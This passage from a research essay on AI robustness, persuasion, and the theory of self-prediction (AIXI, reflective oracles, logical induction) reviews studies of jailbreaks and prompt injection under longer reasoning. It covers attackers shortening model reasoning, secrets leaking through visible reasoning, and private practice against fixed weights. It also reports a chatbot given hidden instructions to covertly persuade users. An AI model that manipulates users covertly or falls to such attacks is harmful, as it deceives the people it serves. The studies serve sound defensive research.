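|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

More reasoning clearly helped, but the testers still succeeded after about 23 attempts at the highest level. They needed roughly the same number of attempts at each of the three middle levels.

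Longer reasoning did not help when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker could usually rephrase a harmful request so that answering it no longer clearly broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues argue that to resist manipulation, a model must separate the parts of its input, have clear rules to follow, know those rules, and apply them to unfamiliar cases. They found that extra reasoning helps with the last of these, but did not study the other three.

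Attackers could also interfere with the model's reasoning. They could get o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to fool, though o1-preview resisted this better. But at every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model had reasoned longest than in cases of median length. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. A model that controlled its own reasoning well would stop such loops, so this is some evidence that better metacognition would help.

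Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 12 open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* The prompts included an explicit rule to ignore injected instructions. When the researchers raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of these instructions that the model QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. As in OpenAI's study, extra reasoning made little difference to whether models refused harmful requests.

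They also found that longer reasoning is a disadvantage if an attacker can read it. A model asked to protect a password might mention it while working out that it must not reveal it. If each token had a 0.01% chance of giving the secret away, the risk would be about 1% over 100 tokens but 80% over 16,000. In the injection tests, as one model's reasoning got longer, the share of cases in which it stayed free of the attacker's instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. This isn't always dangerous, because a model may consider an instruction and then reject it. The risk is greater if the reasoning is public, or if the model can use tools before it has finished thinking.

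*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning added more protection when the underlying model was already more robust, and attributed this to training on data similar to what the model meets in an attack. Longer reasoning therefore supplements training against attacks but doesn't replace it. It is also not enough to stop strong attackers. In Anthropic's coding tests, the stronger attacker succeeded on most attempts against Claude Opus 5 even with reasoning turned on.

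### How well people resist manipulation

People have metacognition and still fall for deception. Schneier and Raghavan point out that con artists often get past people's defences slowly, by building trust over many conversations before asking for anything. Each step seems normal, so nothing triggers the interruption reflex.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation. Elite debaters, who had researched the policies and could earn bonuses, moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a conversation about something else. AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI increased donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers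 did, again compared with an unrelated conversation.

Changing one's mind is reasonable if the arguments are good. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that participants, though able to monitor what they were reading, were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones.

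Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion that people were not supposed to notice. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in everyday life. For some, it argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

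This result doesn't show that people strongly resist covert persuasion, because 40% of the covert group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned the subject. If all of the effect came from the other 60%, it would be about 0.057 standard deviations for them, which is still small, but most of them had met the argument only a few times, in passing. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to present it favourably. Participants' opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. People therefore don't reliably resist a hidden persuader when they discuss the subject with it properly.

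People's ability to notice manipulation may still have protected them indirectly, because the chatbot had to avoid arousing suspicion and so could rarely raise the subject. Even an unreliable monitor can therefore limit a manipulator that has to avoid being caught.

### Whether being easy to manipulate rules out general intelligence

Most definitions of general AI, including Shane Legg's, take people as the standard, and people can be manipulated. Being manipulated therefore counts against calling a system general AI only if the system falls for tricks that typical people see through.

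Schneier and Raghavan judged in January 2026 that language models were far more gullible than people, and often fell for flattery or false urgency that wouldn't fool a child. They repeated a story about a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water. Newer models resist many of the simple tricks, so the comparison with people now depends more on what determined attackers can do.

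That comparison is hard to make fairly. An automated attacker may get 200 attempts at a model that remembers none of them. Nobody can erase a person's memory after each failed attempt, but people might do much worse if someone could. This suggests that some of the difference comes from the situation rather than from intelligence. But AI systems are in that situation, so the weakness still matters for deciding what to trust them with.

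### Copies and fixed weights

An attack that works on one copy of a model may work on all the others. A fraudulent email that fools one person in ten will fool about 100 people out of 1,000, but an email that reliably fools one copy of a model may fool most of 1,000 copies. It may not fool them all, because the copies have different users and tasks, and their responses usually involve some randomness.

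Using models from several companies would give less variety than using several people. Kohli estimated that the nine models gave the equivalent of 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, depending on the task, while people gave 4.0 to 5.8. The comparison may favour people, because their majority view defined the right answers.

Copying also helps defenders. The telephone scammer who posed as a police officer deceived restaurant managers over many years, partly because each new manager had to learn of the trick separately. A developer who discovers an attack on a model can update every copy at once. Copies are more vulnerable than people to an attack that spreads before anyone notices it, but they can be less vulnerable afterwards if the update removes the underlying weakness and not just one version of the attack.

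Fixed weights also have mixed effects. A person who has just turned away a fraudster will be more careful with the next caller, but a model with fixed weights and no record of earlier attempts will be as easy to fool on the hundredth attempt as on the first. An attacker with access to the same model can also practise on it in private. Outside software can record repeated attempts and block the user, but it can't detect private practice. A model that kept learning while in use could become harder to fool in the same way twice, but an attacker could also try to corrupt what it learned, as the four clients with wrong labels did in the federated learning experiment.

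## What has been proved about the limits of learning and of self-prediction

Experiments can show that today's systems are easily fooled or misjudge their own answers, but not that every future system will share these weaknesses. A mathematical proof could rule out a whole class of systems. In 2024 a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists claimed to have proved that nobody can create human-like AI by learning from data in a realistic amount of time. A much older argument proves that no system can always predict its own actions, whether engineers trained it or designed it by hand.

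### A claimed proof that learning can't reach human-level AI

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer who works under ideal conditions. The engineer can collect perfect examples of what people do in different situations, use any training method, present or future, and assume that a suitable program exists. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

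Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described by n bits, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in that situation. If 2 out of 10 behaviours would be human-like, random choice succeeds 20% of the time, and the program has to do slightly better. The required margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. The engineer only has to succeed with a probability that isn't negligible.

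Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and argue that it is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a polynomial in n, such as n³. When n = 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish n³ (a million) steps in a thousandth of a second, but would take about 40 trillion years to finish 2ⁿ steps.

The proof works by contradiction:

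1. It starts from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. Someone supplies strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that either a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true.
2. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. Give it Hirahara's examples, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
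3. Test the resulting program on new examples. If it gets 51,000 out of 100,000 right, it has done far better than a coin toss plausibly would, so a good short program must exist.
4. If repeated attempts never beat chance, conclude that there is no such program.

A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore also solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible if that problem is intractable.

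Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that claims that general AI is inevitable in the near future are false, and that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They apply the same conclusion to broad abilities such as language and reasoning. They argue that building these abilities separately would not help, because any fast way to build and join them would also be a fast way to build the whole system.

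Even if the theorem applied to real AI, it would not favour a separate reasoning mechanism over learning alone. It covers any method of producing the program, including writing parts of it by hand, so adding a monitor would not avoid the difficulty.

### Where the proof fails

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the learning problem in the proof is supposed to be about human behaviour, but Hirahara's examples can come from any source that a fast program can imitate. A method that learns human behaviour quickly might fail on those examples, and its failure would not show whether a good short program exists. Step 2 therefore works only for a method that can learn from every such source, which is far more than human-like AI requires.

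The same proof would also show that nobody can train a network to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which researchers have been doing since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, a task that only requires finding the brightness at which the label changes. With 1,000 examples spread evenly over the brightness scale, a learner could put the boundary halfway between the brightest "dark" picture and the dimmest "bright" one, and would misclassify fewer than 0.1% of new pictures on average.

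Learning is possible here because the rule is simple. If each situation is described by only 20 bits, there are 1,048,576 situations and 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible ways to label them 0 or 1. If every labelling were equally likely, seeing half of the labels would not help predict the rest. Human behaviour is much more regular than that. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves.

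One defence of the proof is that it allows only data that a fast program can generate, rather than completely arbitrary data. Guerzhoy replies that this excludes too little. A fast program can generate the outputs of a cryptographic function, which may be impossible to learn from examples. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything similar.

People may be able to carry out almost any procedure, including a cryptographic one, but Guerzhoy doubts that they can do so in their heads. If they use pen and paper, their written steps could become training data and make the procedure easier to learn. If a person encrypted messages with a secret list of random numbers, neither a learner nor another person could predict the result without the list.

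To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that learning it is hard even for methods well suited to it. Convolutional networks, for example, learn from photographs more easily because their structure suits the way pictures are organised. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning will reach general AI.

This objection defeats the theorem as a proof about human-level AI. The evidence from language models also makes its conclusion implausible. If 1,000 of 100,000 possible tokens would continue a text naturally, a random choice would be natural 1% of the time, but a modern model's choice is nearly always natural. Success at one length of text doesn't formally contradict a theorem about how difficulty grows. But van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail to meet the low standard they set, which is very hard to believe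 for written language.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) finds that many other arguments against language models are also claims about what they can learn, even when they seem to be about what a network can represent. LeCun's argument about world models is one example. A large enough network could probably represent a world model, so the dispute is whether training on text would produce one.

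Guerzhoy also questions the unproved assumption behind results like Hirahara's, roughly that certain hard problems have no fast solution (P ≠ NP). Physical processes on Earth produced people who use language. If producing such creatures were intractable, either the assumption would be false or something exponentially unlikely would have happened. This is a reasonable challenge to claims of absolute impossibility. But evolution had billions of years and did not learn from recordings of human behaviour, so its success doesn't show that an engineer could do the same with text.

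### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Researchers have proved more definite limits for the transformer, the network design behind most language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens in the prompt at once. With 100 layers, it can do about 100 operations in sequence before it produces the next token, however long the prompt is.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 lines, each defining a new true-or-false value from earlier ones, and asks for the last value. If each line depends on the one before, the obvious method takes 1,000 steps in sequence. Some long chains have shortcuts. To track five cards through 1,000 swaps, a network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs and keep pairing the results until one remains, which takes 10 rounds because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The number of rounds still grows by one each time the number of swaps doubles.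 Most computer scientists believe the true-or-false problem has no comparable shortcut in general.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result as saying that a transformer can solve a problem in one pass only if the problem can be expressed in a logic with statements about "all", "some" or "most" positions in the input. The result assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows only slowly as the input gets longer. Computer scientists widely believe that this logic cannot express the true-or-false problem, but nobody has proved it.

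A model that writes out its reasoning can get around the limit. It reads each token back in before producing the next, so writing 1,000 tokens gives it 1,000 passes in sequence. In the example, it could write down the value for each line and look it up when a later line uses it. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that the gain depends on how many tokens the model may write. If that number can grow as any polynomial in the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time.

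The limit is therefore serious only if machine learning "alone" means a bare network that answers immediately. Such a network can't review its answer before giving it and has little computation available to simulate a long response, which fits Binder and colleagues' finding that models could not predict features of a story they would write. Once a model can reason at length, this theory gives no reason to think that a hand-written monitor could solve any tractable problem that a transformer couldn't.

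But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves, for simplified tasks, that training can find weights that also work on problems longer than those in the training data. The results also assume that the model carries out every step correctly. A real model makes mistakes, so it has to catch and correct them to complete a very long chain of steps.

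### Why no system can always predict itself

Suppose a program called Contrary can press a left or a right button. It works in two steps:

1. Ask a predictor which button Contrary will press.
2. Press the other one.

Contrary presses the opposite button to the one the predictor names. If the predictor never answers, Contrary never presses either button, which the predictor has also failed to predict. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It holds however the predictor works, so a larger network, better training or hand-written logic can't avoid it.

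Giving the predictor more computing power doesn't help either, as long as Contrary has time to run it. Suppose Contrary has a million steps in which to act and the predictor takes 900,000. Contrary can run the predictor and still have 100,000 steps left to do the opposite of what it predicts. A predictor that took two million steps could be right, because Contrary would have to act before it finished.

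A separate self-reasoning module has the same limit as a learned one. If the module passes its prediction of the system's next action to the rest of the system, the system can do something else. If the module doesn't pass the prediction on, the prediction may be right, but the system can't use it to correct itself.

A module that can block actions can make some of its predictions come true. If it predicts that the system won't send an email, it can block the email. Developers often need this kind of guarantee more than a forecast. But the module's own decision is now part of the whole system's behaviour, and the module can't always predict that decision.

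People have the same limit, since anyone told which hand they will raise can raise the other. A definition of general AI based on human abilities therefore can't reasonably require perfect self-prediction. Guerzhoy notes that the physicist Roger Penrose has used Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which rest on similar self-reference, to argue that human thought goes beyond what an ordinary computer can do. But the diagonal argument doesn't support the idea that people predict themselves perfectly.

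The argument also doesn't rule out useful self-prediction. Most actions aren't chosen to contradict a prediction, and a system can often find a forecast that remains accurate after the system takes it into account. Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 30% of tasks when it expects none, and its error rate falls by half a percentage point for each point of error it expects. If it forecasts a 20% error rate, its actual rate falls by 10 points to 20%, so the forecast is correct.

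### An ideal learner outside its world

Self-prediction is also a problem in the theory of ideal agents. In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It considers every environment a computer program could describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates its beliefs as it learns. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) treats AIXI as a gold standard that practical programs should try to approximate.

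AIXI gives an environment ν a starting weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit description. Suppose the simpler environment gives each observation a probability of one half, while the more complex one predicts every observation with certainty. After ten observations that match the complex environment's predictions, the two have equal weight, and after twenty the complex one has 1,024 times the weight of the simpler one.

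With this kind of learning, an agent's predictions come to match what happens if the true environment is among those the agent considers, a condition researchers call having a grain of truth. Otherwise, the predictions may never match. For example, a learner that considers only coins with a fixed bias will never learn to predict one that strictly alternates between heads and tails.

AIXI considers only environments that a program can describe. No program can carry out AIXI's own calculations, so AIXI doesn't consider any environment that contains itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game. AIXI could learn that a certain action makes the screen go dark, but not that the action destroys the computer that chooses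 its actions.

Adding other agents makes this worse. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two agents that each try to learn how the other behaves. If the first agent's strategy is missing from the second's list of possibilities, a designer can add it. But the second agent then has different beliefs and may choose a new strategy, which may be missing from the first agent's list. Adding that strategy can change the first agent's behaviour, and so on. To avoid this cycle, the designer needs a list that already contains the best strategies of agents that use it.

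The most direct repair is to let the agent treat its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter analysed this version, joint AIXI, and proved that it can fail even in an environment that repeats each action back to the agent. The failure requires a sequence of actions that no program could produce, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. A small change to how it calculates probabilities removes the failure in every environment without randomness. It is still unknown whether the change also works in environments with randomness.

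### Reflective oracles and Self-AIXI

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a different way for a program to get answers about itself. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above some number q. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher than q and no if it is lower, but may answer at random if the two are equal.

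That exception is enough to deal with Contrary. Suppose Contrary queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, Contrary would never output 1, and if it always answered no, Contrary would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, Contrary outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half. The oracle is allowed to answer at random in that case, so its answers are consistent.

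The oracle gives the right probability that Contrary will press each button, but doesn't predict which one it will press. This is a weaker kind of self-knowledge, but it is enough for a theory of agents. A version of AIXI with access to such an oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Meulemans and colleagues explain that a program can approximate some reflective oracles by making guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, although nobody can tell when they have settled.

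Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns one set of beliefs about its environment and another about its own future behaviour, then chooses the action that looks best given both. Suppose an agent can pay 30 for a course that is worth 50 if it later does the exercises and nothing if it doesn't. AIXI assumes that it will make the best choice later, so it expects to gain 20. If Self-AIXI has learned that it does the exercises only 40% of the time, it expects to lose 10 and turns the course down. As Self-AIXI makes better choices, it can learn to expect them, and under certain assumptions its behaviour comes to match AIXI's.

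One of those assumptions was that Self-AIXI's own strategy is among the strategies it considers, and Catt and colleagues did not prove that this was possible. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to prove that it is. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) instead has Self-AIXI occasionally act at random, perhaps once in a hundred actions. This allows a proof, without the original's unjustified assumptions, that the agent eventually does nearly as well as it could.

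### Universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so evidence about one does not change its beliefs about the other. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two. Their agent considers hypotheses about whole universes, each covering both the agent and everything around it, and uses a single predictor for its own actions and its observations. It therefore treats its own choices as evidence about the world.

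Suppose the agent plays a game against a copy of itself. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The agent thinks it is equally likely to be in a universe where agents of its kind cooperate 90% of the time or one where they cooperate 10% of the time. If it treats its choice as separate from the world, it gives its copy a 50% chance of cooperating. It then expects 1.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects.

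The embedded agent instead treats its own choice as evidence about which universe it is in. If it cooperates, it is 90% likely to be in the cooperative universe, so its copy cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, the same calculation gives 0.18. It expects 2.46 points from cooperating and 1.72 from defecting, so it cooperates. Many decision theorists would object that the agent should defect because its choice doesn't cause its copy's choice. Meulemans and colleagues defend treating the choice as evidence.

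They also argue that an agent that prefers simple explanations will naturally take such similarities seriously. If one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents take about 2,000, but an agent and its copy take only slightly more than 1,000.

For this to work, the predictor has to handle universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles make this possible. They also prove the existence of an alternative, which they call a reflective universal inductor. Agents built this way can predict one another consistently without an endless chain of predictions about each other's predictions.

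Such an agent doesn't need a separate module for predicting itself. Meulemans and colleagues point out that language models also use one predictor for both their own actions and what they observe. But an ideal agent can also keep a separate model of itself, as Self-AIXI does, so the theory doesn't establish which arrangement is better. It also doesn't show that ordinary training would produce either one, because people specified how both agents turn predictions into choices.

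AIXI is also idealised, because it would need to consider infinitely many programs. Its successors avoid the problem of self-reference but still need far more computation than any real machine could provide. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a serious limitation of the reflective-oracle version. The theory assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it applies to an agent that improves its own program.

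### Accurate beliefs about one's own beliefs

A real reasoner is also uncertain about things that follow from what it already knows, because it hasn't had time to work them out. Someone who has not calculated the millionth digit of pi might reasonably give it a 10% chance of being 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a procedure for assigning such probabilities and improving them over time. Unlike AIXI, this procedure could in principle run on a computer, though it would be far too slow to be practical.

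The procedure works like a betting market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the probability the procedure gives the statement. A conventional program keeps searching for proofs. Simulated traders buy and sell shares at the current prices, each following a betting strategy that an efficient program can calculate. Every day the procedure chooses new prices that limit the traders' profits, and it considers more strategies over time.

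Suppose the market prices the statement "this digit of pi is 7" at 15 cents for one digit after another. A trader who sells a share for each digit receives 15 cents and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents. After 10,000 digits, the trader has made about $500, and the profit would keep growing. The procedure prevents this by moving the prices closer to 10 cents. Similarly, if a statement costs 40 cents and its opposite costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be certain to hold shares worth $1 in total. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how the procedure uses such logical relationships to give sensible probabilities even to statements that nobody can prove or disprove.

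The market's prices are calculated, so the market can also price statements about them. If a statement is priced at 70 cents today, a share in "today's price of that statement is above 60 cents" should cost nearly $1. Otherwise a trader whose strategy can respond to today's prices could keep profiting by buying such shares too cheaply. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the procedure's beliefs about its own beliefs eventually become accurate in this sense. These beliefs come from the same process as its other beliefs, without a separate component for self-knowledge.

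The procedure can also price statements like Contrary, such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". Traders profit by buying when the price is clearly below 50 cents, because the statement is then true, and by selling when the price is clearly above, because it is then false. This trading pushes the price of such statements toward 50 cents over time. The procedure can't predict with certainty which side of 50 cents the exact price will fall on, so it predicts its own prices very well but never perfectly.

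Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. They proved that no efficient strategy can do this to their procedure. This guarantee is very different from resistance to adversarial inputs, because a procedure could misprice its first billion statements and still meet the standard, as long as no strategy could keep profiting forever. An attacker needs only one of those mistakes to get an agent to make a fraudulent payment.

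Garrabrant and colleagues call a procedure that meets their standard a logical inductor. Because it keeps learning from the results, it must eventually stop losing money to any efficient betting strategy. This guarantee is closer to what KataGo lacked when it kept losing to the same strategy, but the proof gives no useful limit on how long the inductor's losses may continue or how large they may become.
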